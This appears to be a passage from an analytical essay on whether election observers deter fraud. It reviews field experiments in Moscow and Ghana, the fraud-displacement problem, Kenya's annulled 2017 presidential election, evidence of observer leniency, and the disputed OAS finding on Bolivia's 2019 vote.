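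### Moscow in 2011: observers who stayed all day

Better evidence that observers can prevent a lot of fraud comes from Russia's parliamentary election of 4 December 2011. Ruben Enikolopov and four colleagues worked with Citizen Observer, a Russian group that sent volunteers to 156 of Moscow's 3,164 ordinary polling stations. Unlike foreign observers on a short visit, the volunteers were supposed to stay for the whole day and the count. The organisers kept the chosen stations secret from officials and volunteers until the last moment, according to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013). Zakharov (2012), one of the researchers, explains in *2011 Russian legislative elections* that they chose the first station in each district and then every 25th.

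The ruling party, United Russia, officially won 46.6% in Moscow, but observers reduced its share by 10.8 points at the stations they watched. The researchers concluded that fraud had given the party at least 635,000 votes in the city. They call this a minimum because it assumes that the volunteers prevented all the fraud at their stations, which they did not. Volunteers reported serious violations at 43 stations and could not get a copy of the official count at 38 more. In a later telephone survey, 430 volunteers said they had been at a station, and 103 of them said that officials had thrown them out.

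If officials had moved fraud from observed stations to others, the comparison would exaggerate the effect, but only slightly. Volunteers were at just 5% of stations, so even if all the fraud they blocked had gone elsewhere, it would have raised United Russia's share at the other stations by about half a percentage point.

Moscow also had an exit poll, which gives a measure of how people voted that does not depend on the official count. Zakharov's early figures, in percentages, show how it compared with the observed stations:

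| | United Russia | Communists | Yabloko (liberal) | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, no major violation | 24.4 | 26.0 | 15.0 | 50.6 |
| Observed, fraud not prevented | 43.1 | 20.0 | 10.3 | 60.1 |
| All observed stations | 33.8 | 23.1 | 12.6 | 55.3 |
| Exit poll | 27.5 | 25.5 | 15.7 | 50.3 |
| Official result for Moscow | 46.5 | 19.3 | 8.5 | 61.4 |

The results at stations without major violations were close to the exit poll, while the official result was far from it. United Russia's share was therefore much more likely to be lower at observed stations because there was less fraud than because the volunteers changed how people voted. Voters also could not have known in advance which stations would have volunteers. The comparison is imperfect, since stations may have been clean partly because United Russia was weak there, and some of the party's voters may have refused to answer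 the poll.

The volunteers seem to have prevented more than ballot stuffing. For every 100 registered voters, the observed stations recorded about 19 votes for United Russia and 37 other ballots, while the official figures for the whole city work out at about 29 and 33. Ballot stuffing would add votes for United Russia without reducing the other parties' votes, so the lower citywide figure for other ballots suggests that some officials also miscounted genuine ballots or changed the totals.

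*Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology* points out that the Indonesian and Moscow studies rely on results reported by the government. Altering the figures after they left a polling station could therefore hide some of the observers' effect. Zakharov reports signs of such alterations at 18 of 118 stations in the Moscow sample, including three large changes in United Russia's favour. These changes would make the 10.8-point estimate too low.

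The Moscow result does not hold for Russia as a whole, and the researchers did not claim it did. In the same election, Buzin, Brondum and Robertson (*Election observer effects*, 2016) randomly assigned 768 observers to polling stations in 21 Russian cities and found only small effects on turnout and the ruling party's vote. An evaluation of Golos, another Russian observer group, published by USAID (2022), found lower vote shares for United Russia at the stations Golos watched but little evidence that its observers had prevented ballot stuffing. Golos had not assigned its observers at random, so they may have gone to places where the party was already weaker.

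Later research also measured outcomes other than vote share. In a study of St Petersburg's 2021 election, *Nabliudenie kak institutsionalnyi faktor*, Eltsova compared similar polling stations with and without observers. Those with observers had lower turnout and a smaller share of votes cast outside the station, for example at voters' homes, where fraud is harder to see. These measures are better evidence of padded results than the incumbent's vote share alone, but the visits were not random, so real differences between neighbourhoods could explain part of the gap.

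The effects in the 21 cities may have been small because there was less fraud to prevent than in Moscow, or because officials cheated regardless of who was watching. Maria Petrova, one of the Moscow researchers, thought that people committing fraud in Moscow may have been "a little bit afraid" of the observers. Officials have less reason to fear observers if they expect no punishment or if their superiors can change the figures later.

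## Ghana in 2008 and 2012: fraud that moves away from observers

When researchers compare the stations observers visited with the rest, as Hyde did in Armenia, they assume that the unvisited stations show what would have happened without observers. This assumption fails if a party that meets an observer at one station cheats at another instead. Two experiments in Ghana measured this displacement. The observers in both were Ghanaian citizens working for the Coalition of Domestic Election Observers (CODEO), an umbrella group of civil society organisations.

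### How displacement distorts the comparison

In a hypothetical constituency with 100 polling stations, a party would add 50 fake votes at each station if nobody were watching, or 5,000 in all. Observers go to 40 stations, and the party adds only 20 fake votes at each of those, which costs it 1,200 votes (40 × 30). If it moves half of those votes to the 60 unwatched stations, each of them will have 60 fake votes instead of 50.

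A researcher who compares the two groups finds a gap of 40 votes per station and concludes that the observers prevented 1,600 fake votes (40 votes × 40 stations). The observers actually prevented 600, because the party added 4,400 fake votes instead of 5,000. If the party had moved all 1,200, the gap would have grown to 50 votes per station and the observers would have prevented nothing. In this example, the observers appear more effective when the party moves more fraud.

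More generally, suppose observers cover a share *c* of stations and reduce fraud by *d* votes at each, and a fraction *f* of that fraud moves to unwatched stations in the same constituency. The gap between watched and unwatched stations is then

*d* × [1 + *f* × *c* / (1 − *c*)],

while the average reduction across all stations is only *d* × *c* × (1 − *f*). With few stations covered, as in Moscow, the distortion is small, but with 80% covered the gap can be five times *d*.

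Researchers can solve this by randomising at two levels: first which constituencies get any observers, and then which stations within those constituencies get one. The constituencies without observers supply the missing baseline, which is 50 fake votes per station in the example. Compared with that baseline, watched stations have 30 fewer fake votes, unwatched stations in the same constituency have 10 more, and the average across all stations in the constituency is 6 fewer. The design can also detect the opposite spillover, where news of observers reduces fraud even at stations they don't visit. It still assumes that fraud does not cross constituency boundaries.

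### Voter registration in 2008

Ichino and Schündeln, in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, used this design to study voter registration. A party that plans to stuff ballot boxes needs extra names on the register, or turnout may look suspiciously high. Ghana had no national identity card, so officials could not check who people were, and the authorities almost never prosecuted anyone for registering falsely. The Electoral Commission expected about 800,000 new voters in 2008 and registered nearly 2 million, which brought the provisional register above the estimated adult population. Some of the excess came from people who had lost their voter cards and registered again by mistake, but the two main parties also accused each other of transporting supporters to register illegally.

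The researchers grouped constituencies in four of Ghana's ten regions by their results in the previous parliamentary election. From each group they drew one constituency to receive observers and two to receive none, for a total of 13 with observers and 26 without. Together, the 39 constituencies contained 868 electoral areas, the small units in which people register. In the 13 constituencies with observers, the researchers drew about a quarter of the areas for visits. The observers arrived unannounced, stayed an hour or two, and came back later for up to a full day. Despite bad roads and a confused timetable, they reached 65 of the 77 areas on their lists and only 25 of the other 791.

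The number of registered voters had grown by about 26% since 2004 in an average area. Within the constituencies that had observers, growth was 3.5 percentage points smaller in the areas chosen for visits than in the others, a reduction of about one-sixth. But each observed area within 5 km added about 2.7 points to an unobserved area's growth. The estimates below compare four kinds of area with those in constituencies that had no observers:

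| Electoral area | Difference in growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Observed, no other observed area within 5 km | −7.6 |
| Observed, one other within 5 km | −5.9 |
| Unobserved, no observed area within 5 km | −4.1 |
| Unobserved, one within 5 km | −1.4 |

Observers therefore seem to have discouraged extra registrations across the whole constituency, while pushing some of them into neighbouring areas. In an unobserved area with two observed neighbours, registrations would have grown by 1.3 points more than if the constituency had received no observers (−4.1 + 2 × 2.7 = +1.3). The constituency-wide effect of 4.1 points is the least certain of these estimates, since it falls just short of statistical significance.

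Ichino and Schündeln also considered whether the observers had made officials stricter or slower, which would reduce registration without stopping any fraud. In a later survey, about 60% of officials in areas observers had visited said they asked people for identification, compared with 56% elsewhere. This is weak evidence because many of those officials had not worked during registration. The effect of distance is more convincing. Registration increased more in nearby areas that were closer to the ones observers visited, as one would expect if party agents were driving people to the next registration centre.

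A simpler analysis that ignored neighbouring areas found a gap of 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Displacement hid the observers' effect here, whereas it exaggerated the effect in the invented example. Registration also grew more in observed areas that had other observed areas 5 to 10 km away, so some of the displaced registrations seem to have ended up in observed areas, perhaps after the observer had left.

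Overall, the researchers estimate that the observers reduced registrations by 4,600 in the 13 constituencies. If observers had the same effect nationwide, they would have reduced registrations by about 87,000, more than the opposition's winning margin of under 50,000 votes in the presidential election. However, the constituencies were not a representative sample, and parties might respond differently to a national programme. The estimate also does not show which party would have gained.

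### Election day in 2012

Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2017), in *Electoral Fraud or Violence*, worked with CODEO to study polling day itself. They divided 60 constituencies into 23 competitive ones and 37 strongholds, where one party dominates. They varied the share of stations that observers covered in each constituency, leaving none without observers. The online appendix covers 2,310 polling stations, of which 1,292 were assigned an observer. Observers were assigned to 37% of stations in the low-coverage constituencies, 45% at medium coverage and 78% at high coverage.

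The study's baseline is the unobserved stations in low-coverage constituencies. It is less reliable than the 2008 baseline because parties may have moved some fraud to those stations too. If they did, the study overstates how much fraud observers prevented and understates how much they displaced.

The researchers measured turnout, which ballot stuffing pushes up, and counted stations where it was unusually high by a standard statistical rule for outliers. They also recorded intimidation during voting. All the figures below are percentages:

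| | Observed, low | Observed, medium | Observed, high | Unobserved, low | Unobserved, medium | Unobserved, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout, competitive | 85 | 80 | 81 | 92 | 86 | 85 |
| Turnout, strongholds | 84 | 83 | 84 | 87 | 85 | 86 |
| Unusually high turnout, competitive | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Unusually high turnout, strongholds | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Intimidation, competitive | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 30 | 10 |
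| Intimidation, strongholds | 2 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 6 |

Observed stations had lower turnout and fewer suspicious results at every level of coverage, in both kinds of constituency. The evidence that observers reduced fraud at their own stations remained when the researchers excluded every station reporting turnout above 100%. Intimidation was less common at observed stations in four of the six comparisons.

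The article concludes that parties moved fraud to unobserved stations in their strongholds and violence to unobserved stations in competitive areas. It suggests this is because relocating fraud at short notice requires a strong local network, which a dominant party has, while intimidating voters at another station requires less organisation.

The appendix supports the claim about violence better than the claim about fraud. In strongholds, the main sign of displaced fraud is that the share of unobserved stations with unusually high turnout rose from 7% to 10%, with a standard error of 5 points on the difference. Average turnout there hardly changed. In competitive constituencies, intimidation at unobserved stations rose from 4% at low coverage to 30% at medium coverage. But this result is odd, because medium coverage was only slightly higher than low coverage, and intimidation fell to 10%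 when coverage was much higher. There were only five competitive constituencies at low coverage and nine at each of the other levels, so a few violent places could explain much of the pattern.

To find the overall effect, Asunka and colleagues combined observed and unobserved stations and compared them with the baseline. Turnout was 5.6 points lower at medium coverage and 2.5 points lower at high coverage, though only the first difference is statistically clear. Intimidation was 2.0 points lower at medium coverage and 5.7 points lower at high coverage, and only the second difference is statistically clear. But in competitive constituencies, intimidation rose by 10.9 points at medium coverage and 5.2 points at high coverage. The researchers describe observers as having no impact on violence there, although both increases are statistically significant in their table. If those increases are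 real, observers made voting in these constituencies more honest but also more dangerous for some voters.

An earlier draft reported larger effects. According to Hanson's *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, it found that observed stations were about 60% less likely to have fraud, with very large displacement of fraud in strongholds. The draft combined ballot stuffing with cases of more votes than registered voters, whereas the published appendix relies on turnout, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

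Ofosu (2019), in *Do Fairer Elections Increase the Responsiveness of Politicians?*, examined 2,160 months of spending by members of parliament (MPs) who won in 2012. The money came from the Constituency Development Fund, a public fund for local projects. MPs from constituencies with intensive monitoring spent 19 percentage points more of their funds than MPs from constituencies with fewer observers. The intensively monitored MPs attended parliament just as often, so they do not seem to have neglected their other work. They may have spent more because they could rely less on fraud to win the next election and needed to please voters instead.

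Higher spending does not prove that roads or clinics improved, and some of the money may have rewarded supporters. But Ofosu compares whole constituencies, so fraud that moves between stations in the same constituency cannot distort the comparison. If displacement had cancelled out the observers' entire effect, it would be hard to explain why their presence on one day changed how MPs spent money for years afterwards.

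### Cheating earlier, or by other means

Party agents in Ghana could avoid observers by driving a few kilometres. A national government can also act months before polling day, when it may control the broadcasters, the public payroll and the list of candidates. Observers had long concentrated on polling day, and Ichino and Schündeln suspect that this had already encouraged Ghana's parties to cheat during registration.

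The political scientists Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno looked for the same pattern in 944 elections held across countries between 1990 and 2007. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?*, they found that the rule of law, the quality of administration and media freedom tended to decline after high-quality monitoring. They attribute this to governments replacing ballot stuffing with tactics that observers are less likely to criticise but that do more lasting damage. For example, a government that takes over television to win an election may keep control of it afterwards.

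Their example is Armenia, where ODIHR had harshly criticised the 2003 election. Before the 2007 parliamentary election, President Kocharian's side encouraged biased media coverage and pressed government employees to campaign for pro-government parties. Those parties won, and the observers judged the election acceptable. Polling-day fraud may not have stopped, since Policy Forum Armenia again found a gap between observed and unobserved stations in 2008.

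The wider correlation is also open to doubt, because strict monitors may go where democracy is already in trouble. Governments also have their own reasons to manipulate elections before polling day. Political Violence at a Glance's *How Incumbents Hide Behind the Law to Subvert Elections* reports that Russians were much less willing to protest when the authorities barred opposition candidates than when they tampered with results on polling day. In mayoral elections, officials were much more likely to reject opposition candidates who had experience in government. A ruler who fears protests more than foreign observers would therefore also choose to bar candidates rather than tamper with results.

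Emily Beaulieu and Hyde found indirect evidence in the behaviour of opposition parties. They studied 453 elections in 107 countries from 1990 to 2002, and Yale Alumni Magazine's *In search of fair elections* reports that boycotts were 19% more likely when international monitors were present. The worst outcome for an opposition party is to lose an unfair election that observers then endorse, so it may prefer to boycott if it expects the government to cheat in ways observers will miss. The magazine also reports that 63% of boycotts were of monitored elections, but this means little by itself, because monitors attended a large share of elections in those years.

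Kelley (2011) disputes the conclusion. Observers often go to elections that already look likely to be flawed, which are also the ones parties boycott. She compared monitored elections with otherwise similar unmonitored ones and found that observers could deter boycotts, but only if they had a good reputation. An opposition party has more reason to compete if it trusts the observers to report what it complains about. Kelley's result weakens the boycott evidence considerably, but it does not show that governments have stopped shifting to subtler methods.

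Violence can move to an earlier date as well as to another polling station. GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, summarises an argument that international observers discourage attacks on polling day but give politicians a reason to intimidate opponents beforehand, when fewer outsiders are watching. So a peaceful election day may reflect successful intimidation weeks earlier.

Long-term observers can report on biased coverage, barred candidates and pressure on public employees, but they can still arrive too late. Ghana's registration in 2008 ended almost four months before the vote, before an ODIHR core team or the Carter Center's long-term observers would normally have arrived. Both could have seen the public exhibition of the provisional register in October, when people could challenge suspicious names. To deter false registration itself, a mission would have to send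 a separate team in July.

The 2008 experiment suggests that such a team could help, since a few observers reduced inflated registration even after counting what moved elsewhere. But a slanted news bulletin or a rejected nomination is harder to assess than a stuffed ballot box, and it is harder to establish who ordered it. Even with good evidence, foreign governments may not respond. Simpser and Donno point out that the United States and the European Union condemned Ukraine's 2004 presidential election only after evidence emerged that officials had falsified votes, despite the earlier crackdown on independent media and the poisoning of the opposition candidate, Viktor Yushchenko. They propose publicly rating leaders' democratic records, so that a poor rating could harm a leader's career after leaving office.

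J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, recommends using technology to monitor elections. A system that covered every polling station would leave parties no unwatched station to use, but it would not solve the problem, because it would also make cheating before polling day more attractive.

### What applies to foreign missions

Parties should have much the same motive to avoid observers whether they are citizens or foreigners, but foreign missions may not have effects as large or as small as those found in Ghana. CODEO could cover most of the stations in a constituency and knew the country well. Foreign missions have far fewer people, and their visits are short, so a party can wait until they leave instead of moving its fraud elsewhere. But a government can lose aid or prestige when a foreign mission criticizes it, which may matter more to a president than to a local party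 agent.

When observers visit few stations, displaced fraud hardly distorts a comparison between visited and unvisited stations, but the observers also prevent little fraud overall. In Armenia, however, foreign observers visited 42% of stations in the first round. If all the fraud they blocked had moved to unvisited stations, the gap between the two groups would have been about 1.7 times the true reduction at visited stations, and the national total of fraudulent votes would not have changed. Hyde's data cannot show how much of the fraud moved, because no comparable part of Armenia was without observers.

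Foreign missions could copy the two-level design, but they would have to leave some areas unobserved on purpose, including places where they expected trouble. To prevent fraud, Zimmerman and Young's *Spillover Effects of Observers in Ghana* instead recommends concentrating citizen observers near the places where people expect most of it. A mission that does this may stop more cheating, but its sample of stations will be less representative. If it spreads its observers at random, parties will find unwatched stations nearby. Even a competent and honest mission can then report clean voting at the stations it visited while fraud continues a few kilometres away.

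## Kenya in 2017 and Bolivia in 2019: credible observers whose verdicts were overturned or disputed

Observers can miss problems that arise after they have stopped looking. In Kenya's general election on 8 August 2017, President Uhuru Kenyatta faced Raila Odinga, the leader of the opposition alliance NASA. On 10 August several well-known observer missions praised the voting. The next day the electoral commission declared Kenyatta the winner by about 1.4 million votes, and on 1 September the Supreme Court annulled the result.

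### How Kenya's results travelled

Officials at each of the 40,883 polling stations counted the ballots by hand and wrote the totals on Form 34A, which the party agents signed. They then typed the presidential figures into a tablet, scanned the form, and were supposed to send both to the constituency centre and the national centre in Nairobi at the same time. Constituency officials added up their stations' results on Form 34B, and the commission's chairman combined the 290 constituency totals on Form 34C. The scans would let people in Nairobi check the constituency totals against the original forms.

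The typed figures reached Nairobi quickly, but many of the scanned forms did not. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Interim Statement* (2017) traced this partly to the tablets' software. Where the signal was weak, a prompt let officials send the figures without the form, but they could not send the form later because the software allowed only one transmission for each contest. About 30,000 scans arrived on election night, so the commission was displaying totals for more than a quarter of stations without a form to support them. Odinga said that hackers had altered the figures.

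### What the missions said on 10 August

All three of the main statements came out before the commission had finished tallying. The Carter Center (2017), whose mission John Kerry, the former US secretary of state, led with Aminata Touré, a former prime minister of Senegal, was the most open about the trouble. It called the electronic transmission "unreliable" and said it could not yet give an overall assessment. The EU Election Observation Mission, in its *Preliminary Statement* (2017), reserved its final judgement until after the tallying and any court petitions. The African Union Election Observer Mission, in its *Preliminary Statement* (2017), also thought a final verdict might be premature. But each of them included some broader praise:

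| | Carter Center | EU | African Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Polling stations visited** | 424 | 631 | 464 |
| **Stations where observers rated voting well** | 96% | 94% | No figure |
| **Counts attended** | No figure | 44 | 37 |
| **Broadest praise** | Paper forms gave a "verifiable mechanism" for tallying | The commission had shown "commitment to transparency" over results | Voting, counting and transmission "met the standards" |

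The EU and the African Union together attended at most 81 counts, or 0.2% of the total. The EU mission also acknowledged that the polling stations it observed were not fully representative, because it had kept observers out of the north-east for security reasons.

This may have affected what the EU mission learned about transmission. It reported that officials had properly entered and sent the presidential results in "almost all cases" at the 44 counts. If that included the scanned forms, a random sample of 44 should have contained about 12 failures (44 × 27%). Either the observers were mostly in places with a good signal, or they saw officials send the figures and did not check whether the form was sent too.

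### Why the court annulled the election

The Supreme Court of Kenya's majority judgment in *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017* (2017) found no evidence of unlawful conduct in voter registration, voting or counting. The judges and the observers agreed about those stages, and the case was decided on what happened after the count.

Kenyan law required the commission to send every Form 34A electronically, verify the results against the forms and publish them online. When the chairman declared the result, the commission admitted that it had no results from 11,883 stations. Four days later it still lacked authentic forms from 5,015 stations, representing up to 3.5 million votes, more than twice Kenyatta's margin. The commission's lawyers argued that it could rely on the constituency forms because an earlier court ruling had made constituency results final. The judges replied that the ruling stopped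 the chairman from changing those results but did not excuse him from checking them. Kenyatta's lawyer compared the transmission system to a *matatu*, a Kenyan minibus, arguing that only the passengers, meaning the results, mattered. The majority disagreed because, without the scans, nobody could check that the results received matched those sent from the polling stations.

A commission director had sworn that every results form carried watermarks, serial numbers and other protections against forgery. When the court's registrar inspected the forms, 56 constituency forms had no watermark and five had no signature from the official in charge. The national form had neither a watermark nor a serial number, and the commission produced only a certified copy. The judges also received no satisfactory explanation of why about 459,000 more people had voted for a president than for a governor, when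 voters received both ballots together.

The court ordered the commission to open its servers to the parties and to two independent computer experts. The commission withheld the live access logs and instead supplied a hard disk of logs it had already downloaded, without saying where they came from. Logs from the servers could have confirmed or refuted the hacking claim. The judges therefore drew the conclusion least favourable to the commission, that someone had broken into the system, officials had interfered with the data, or the commission had bungled the transmission and could not verify its own results.

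The court did not decide which of these had happened. It found no misconduct by Kenyatta and could not say how many votes the failures affected. It read the law to mean that a serious enough breach of constitutional principles was grounds to annul an election, whoever had won. Some evidence suggests that Kenyatta did win. The EU mission checked 1,558 station forms from 82 constituencies and found arithmetical anomalies in 2.3% and altered figures in 3%, with no obvious advantage to either side. ELOG, a network of Kenyan citizen observers, ran a parallel vote tabulation, which tampering during transmission could not have affected. It put Kenyatta at about 54%, close to his official share.

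The observers therefore may not have missed a stolen election, but they were wrong to express confidence in a stage they had barely examined. Quartz Africa (2017) reported that observers did not see how the results were transmitted and accepted the commission's promise to verify them. The Supreme Court of Kenya likewise said that hardly any observers had looked beyond counting and tallying at the polling stations, and it refused to treat their interim reports as evidence that the later stages were sound.

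### Did the observers endorse the result?

The missions say that they did not declare Kenya's 2017 election free and fair. Marietje Schaake, the Dutch politician who led the EU mission, said that her team had commented only on election day and had also criticised the rushed preparations and the abuse of state resources (Wanjohi, 2017, *European Union Denies It Declared Kenya's Elections Free and Fair*). *Re-evaluating international observation of Kenya's 2017 elections* (2019) largely supports her, arguing that the missions held back from final verdicts and that their caveats disappeared as the news spread. It cites, among others, a headline in the British newspaper *The Independent* reporting that observers had declared the election fair.

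The missions are right in the narrow sense that none of the three called the election free and fair or approved Kenyatta's victory. The EU's best-known phrase, that it had seen "no signs of centralised or localised manipulation", referred to voting at polling stations. Some journalists made that clear, including Cropley and Lewis, who reported for Reuters that the phrase applied to "the voting process" and that the EU would assess the tallying later.

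But the missions' own statements weaken the defence, the African Union's most of all. The African Union said that party agents had watched officials scan the forms and send them electronically, and that transmission to the commission had met Kenyan and African Union standards. The Carter Center called transmission unreliable the same day. With evidence from 37 counts, the African Union had little basis for such a general claim.

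The EU mission praised the electoral commission's transparency over results when roughly 11,000 forms were still missing from the commission's website. In September the mission said the missing forms had "compromised independent scrutiny". The scans were not all online until 25 August, a week after the deadline for challenging the result in court. The Carter Center was more careful about the electronic system but placed too much trust in the paper backup. The polling station forms may well have been reliable, but the court later doubted the authenticity of some of the constituency forms that officials compiled from them.

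The missions also told Kenyans how to respond. On 9 August the heads of nine missions issued a joint statement, *Post-election communiqué from Heads of International Election Observation Missions* (EU Election Observation Mission, 2017). They called tallying a critical stage but said the commission had a process to ensure integrity and "should be allowed to continue" with it. A day later, in the press release *Democratic commitment demonstrated by the people of Kenya* (2017), Schaake said that candidates must accept that "not winning is a natural part of a democratic competition". She added that the hacking claims needed serious scrutiny and that disputes belonged in court. Her remark about not winning was still odd, because no one had officially lost yet, and Odinga's supporters could reasonably take it as advice to give up. Kerry told reporters that the process "is proving its value thus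 far", according to Sundiata Post's *EU urges Kenyan election commission to post all results online*.

The commission and Kenyatta relied on the observers' reports in court, and both dissenting judges cited them. One wrote that the process had "all the vital features of merit, as all the observers publicly acknowledge" (Horn Affairs, *Text of Kenyan Supreme Court ruling on Presidential election*, 2017). The other, Ndungu, noted in *Supreme Petition* that many observers had hailed the vote as largely free. Since even Supreme Court judges took the observers' statements as approval, the missions cannot blame that reading entirely on headline writers.

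For the rerun on 26 October, the EU mission published its preliminary statement five days after the vote instead of two, so that it could cover some of the tallying. Odinga boycotted the rerun because he thought the reforms inadequate. The Carter Center's final report called the 2017 elections a setback for Kenyan democracy and criticised the slow and opaque tallying, according to the Associated Press' *Carter Center say Kenya's polls were a setback for democracy*. That was a much harsher judgement than the one in August, but it came too late to affect either vote. The Nation's *A look into pivotal role observers play in elections* cites an October Ipsos poll in which 59% of respondents still wanted foreign observers at future elections.

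### Why honest monitors go easy on bad elections

Unlike a single case, Kelley's data can show whether observers were generally too lenient, and why, at least up to 2004. She collected information on 1,324 national elections held between 1975 and 2004, about a third of them monitored, and her team coded more than 40,000 pages of documents from over 600 missions. She identified lenient verdicts by comparing each organisation's judgement with those of other monitors and with the US State Department's human rights reports. More than half of the monitored elections had moderate or serious problems, and more than a fifth were unacceptable, according to the strictest monitor present at each.

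In *D-Minus Elections* (2009), Kelley analysed 591 missions to find out what besides cheating affected their verdicts. Even after she controlled as far as possible for the kind and amount of cheating, missions' endorsements varied with the interests of their member states or donors, the risk of violence, and their hopes of encouraging democracy. Some observers of Azerbaijan's 2013 election later faced questions about bribery, but an honest observer can also endorse a flawed election with good intentions.

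Fear of violence is the easiest motive to sympathise with. A mission that alleges fraud in a tense country may set off riots or a crackdown, and its staff will feel responsible for the deaths. The harm from a lenient verdict is slower and harder to trace. Ethnic violence had followed Kenya's disputed 2007 election, and the missions' statements in 2017 repeatedly urged calm. Such restraint does not always keep the peace. By 17 August, the Carter Center (2017) had already expressed regret over deaths during demonstrations after the result. An opposition that no longer trusts the observers also has one less reason to wait for an orderly investigation.

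The organisations that send missions reflect their member states' interests. Kelley found that regional intergovernmental bodies with more undemocratic members were the least neutral. Governments that rig their own elections have little reason to want a strict precedent. Democracies also have allies they may not want to criticise. Critics often attribute Western observers' mildness in Uganda to the country's large contribution to the African Union's military mission in Somalia. Aid officials have reportedly pressed observers to soften reports that might force donors to suspend their programmes.

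Observers may also reward progress. If a country's last election was a farce and this one is merely poor, a harsh verdict can seem unfair to the reformers who improved it. But an improved election may still not be good enough, and a government can present praise for the improvement as approval of the election. Excusing a poor election because the last one was worse also gives a ruler who has just held a terrible election an easy way to earn praise.

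Fourth, Kelley (2010), in *Election Observers and Their Biases*, used case studies alongside her global data and found that monitors were more willing to condemn open cheating on polling day than earlier abuses, such as biased rules or the misuse of public money. That would help explain the shift to earlier cheating that Simpser and Donno described.

Competition between missions makes all these problems worse, because journalists pay most attention to whoever speaks first. Kelley suggested in 2012 that missions should agree not to make announcements for a fixed number of hours after the polls close. In Kenya in 2017, the three main missions all spoke on the same day, before the electoral commission had announced a result. A delay would let observers see more of the count before commenting on it, though it would not remove the political pressure and might leave rumours unanswered for longer.

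### A lower standard for African elections?

Many African critics suspect that Western observers expect less of African elections. Nic Cheeseman and Brian Klaas calculated that Western groups were 4% less likely to allege fraud in Africa than elsewhere between 1989 and 2012. This is only weak support for the suspicion, but the count doesn't adjust for the quality of the elections. If African elections were worse on average, observers who applied the same standard everywhere should have alleged fraud more often there.

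In *Double standards*, Dodsworth (2018) allowed for this. She studied 633 national elections that Western observers attended in 138 countries between 1991 and 2012. Country experts had scored the quality of each election from 0 to 1, based on vote buying, intimidation, the voter register and other features. She estimated how likely observers were to allege significant fraud at elections with the same score, accounting for wealth, aid, natural resources, the general level of democracy and past unrest.

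For a poor election scoring 0.3, the chance of a fraud allegation was 21% in sub-Saharan Africa and 47% elsewhere. The gap was less certain for 1991–2001, when observers' tolerance of improving countries explained part of it. It was clearer for 2002–2012, especially for elections that were questionable but not blatantly fraudulent. Observers had become more professional by then, and many had signed the 2005 Declaration of Principles, so one would have expected the gap to narrow.

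Her results support some of Kelley's explanations. Observers were about half as likely to allege fraud when an election's score had risen by 0.1 since the previous election as when it had fallen by 0.1. In the later period, riots or protests over fraud after the previous election reduced the chance of an allegation by 13 percentage points on average. The evidence on strategic interests is weaker. US military aid seemed to make allegations less likely after 2002, but the result depended on only three elections, in Egypt, Armenia and Rwanda. Countries that received more development aid faced more allegations, which is the opposite of what critics of donors would predict.

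None of these factors accounts for the African gap, but Dodsworth suggests that habit may help maintain it. In sub-Saharan Africa, the chance that Western observers would allege fraud was 11% if they had not done so at the previous election and 25% if they had. Elsewhere the figures were 26% and 45%. Observers who let one bad election pass may find it awkward to condemn the next, since they would have to explain what had changed. However, the same pattern would appear if some governments cheated repeatedly in ways that the quality score did not capture.

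The data have other weaknesses. Observers judge only the elections they attend, and governments planning the worst fraud may not invite them. The experts scored elections afterwards, so observers' verdicts may have influenced their scores. Dodsworth points out that this should bring the scores closer to the verdicts and make a double standard harder to detect. The measure of observers' verdicts records only whether they publicly alleged major fraud, so it misses criticism deeper in their reports. An unexplained gap could also reflect something about the region that she did not measure, rather than prejudice.

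Kenya in 2017 falls outside her period and does not fit her measure neatly, because the court did not find fraud either. It is better evidence that observers can lose credibility by sounding lenient. In The Monkey Cage's *Do international observers go easy on African elections?* (2018), Dodsworth recounts that disillusioned Kenyans told Kerry on Twitter not to come back for the next election. She describes a similar problem after Zimbabwe's 2018 vote, when observers first issued a joint call for calm, and the more critical reports that some published later got much less attention. She thinks the call may have been the right decision, but that it also damaged the observers' credibility.

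### Bolivia: a charge of fraud that critics disputed

Kelley found no invented allegations of fraud, so she advised readers to assume that the most critical monitor is usually the most credible. She also classed the OAS as one of eight high-quality monitoring organisations. In Bolivia in 2019, the OAS was the critical monitor, and several researchers concluded that it had made a serious mistake.

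President Evo Morales ran for a fourth term on 20 October 2019, although voters had rejected a change to the constitutional term limits in a 2016 referendum. He could avoid a runoff against Carlos Mesa by winning at least 40% of the vote and leading by 10 points. That evening the authorities stopped updating an unofficial quick count with about 84% of tally sheets processed and Morales ahead by 7.9 points. When they resumed almost a day later, his lead was just over 10 points. The OAS mission immediately expressed concern about a "drastic and hard-to-explain change in the trend". The official count, a separate process, gave him 47.1% to Mesa's 36.5%, a lead of 10.6 points.

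The change looks suspicious at first. If all tally sheets covered the same number of votes, Morales needed to lead by about 21 points in the last 16% of them to reach 10 overall:

(10 − 0.84 × 7.9) / 0.16 ≈ 21.

But rural areas, where Morales was strong, tended to report later, and his lead had already been growing before the pause. The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a left-leaning think tank in Washington, made this argument within weeks. In February 2020 John Curiel and Jack Williams, whom CEPR had commissioned, used the results from before the pause to project a final lead of about 10.5 points, almost exactly the official one.

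The OAS also claimed, in an audit the Bolivian government had agreed to, that Morales's vote jumped suddenly in the last 5% of the count. *Do Shifts in Late-Counted Votes Signal Fraud?* (2022), by Nicolás Idrobo, Dorothy Kronick and Francisco Rodríguez, found that the jump came from an unsuitable statistical method and from leaving out some of the last tally sheets. It disappeared once they corrected for these. CEPR's David Rosnick separately found that the OAS's consultant had sorted the times of the tally sheets alphabetically instead of chronologically. The economists Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover, however, used a different comparison and concluded that fraud had been large enough to matter. But on the OAS's two specific claims, its critics have the better case.

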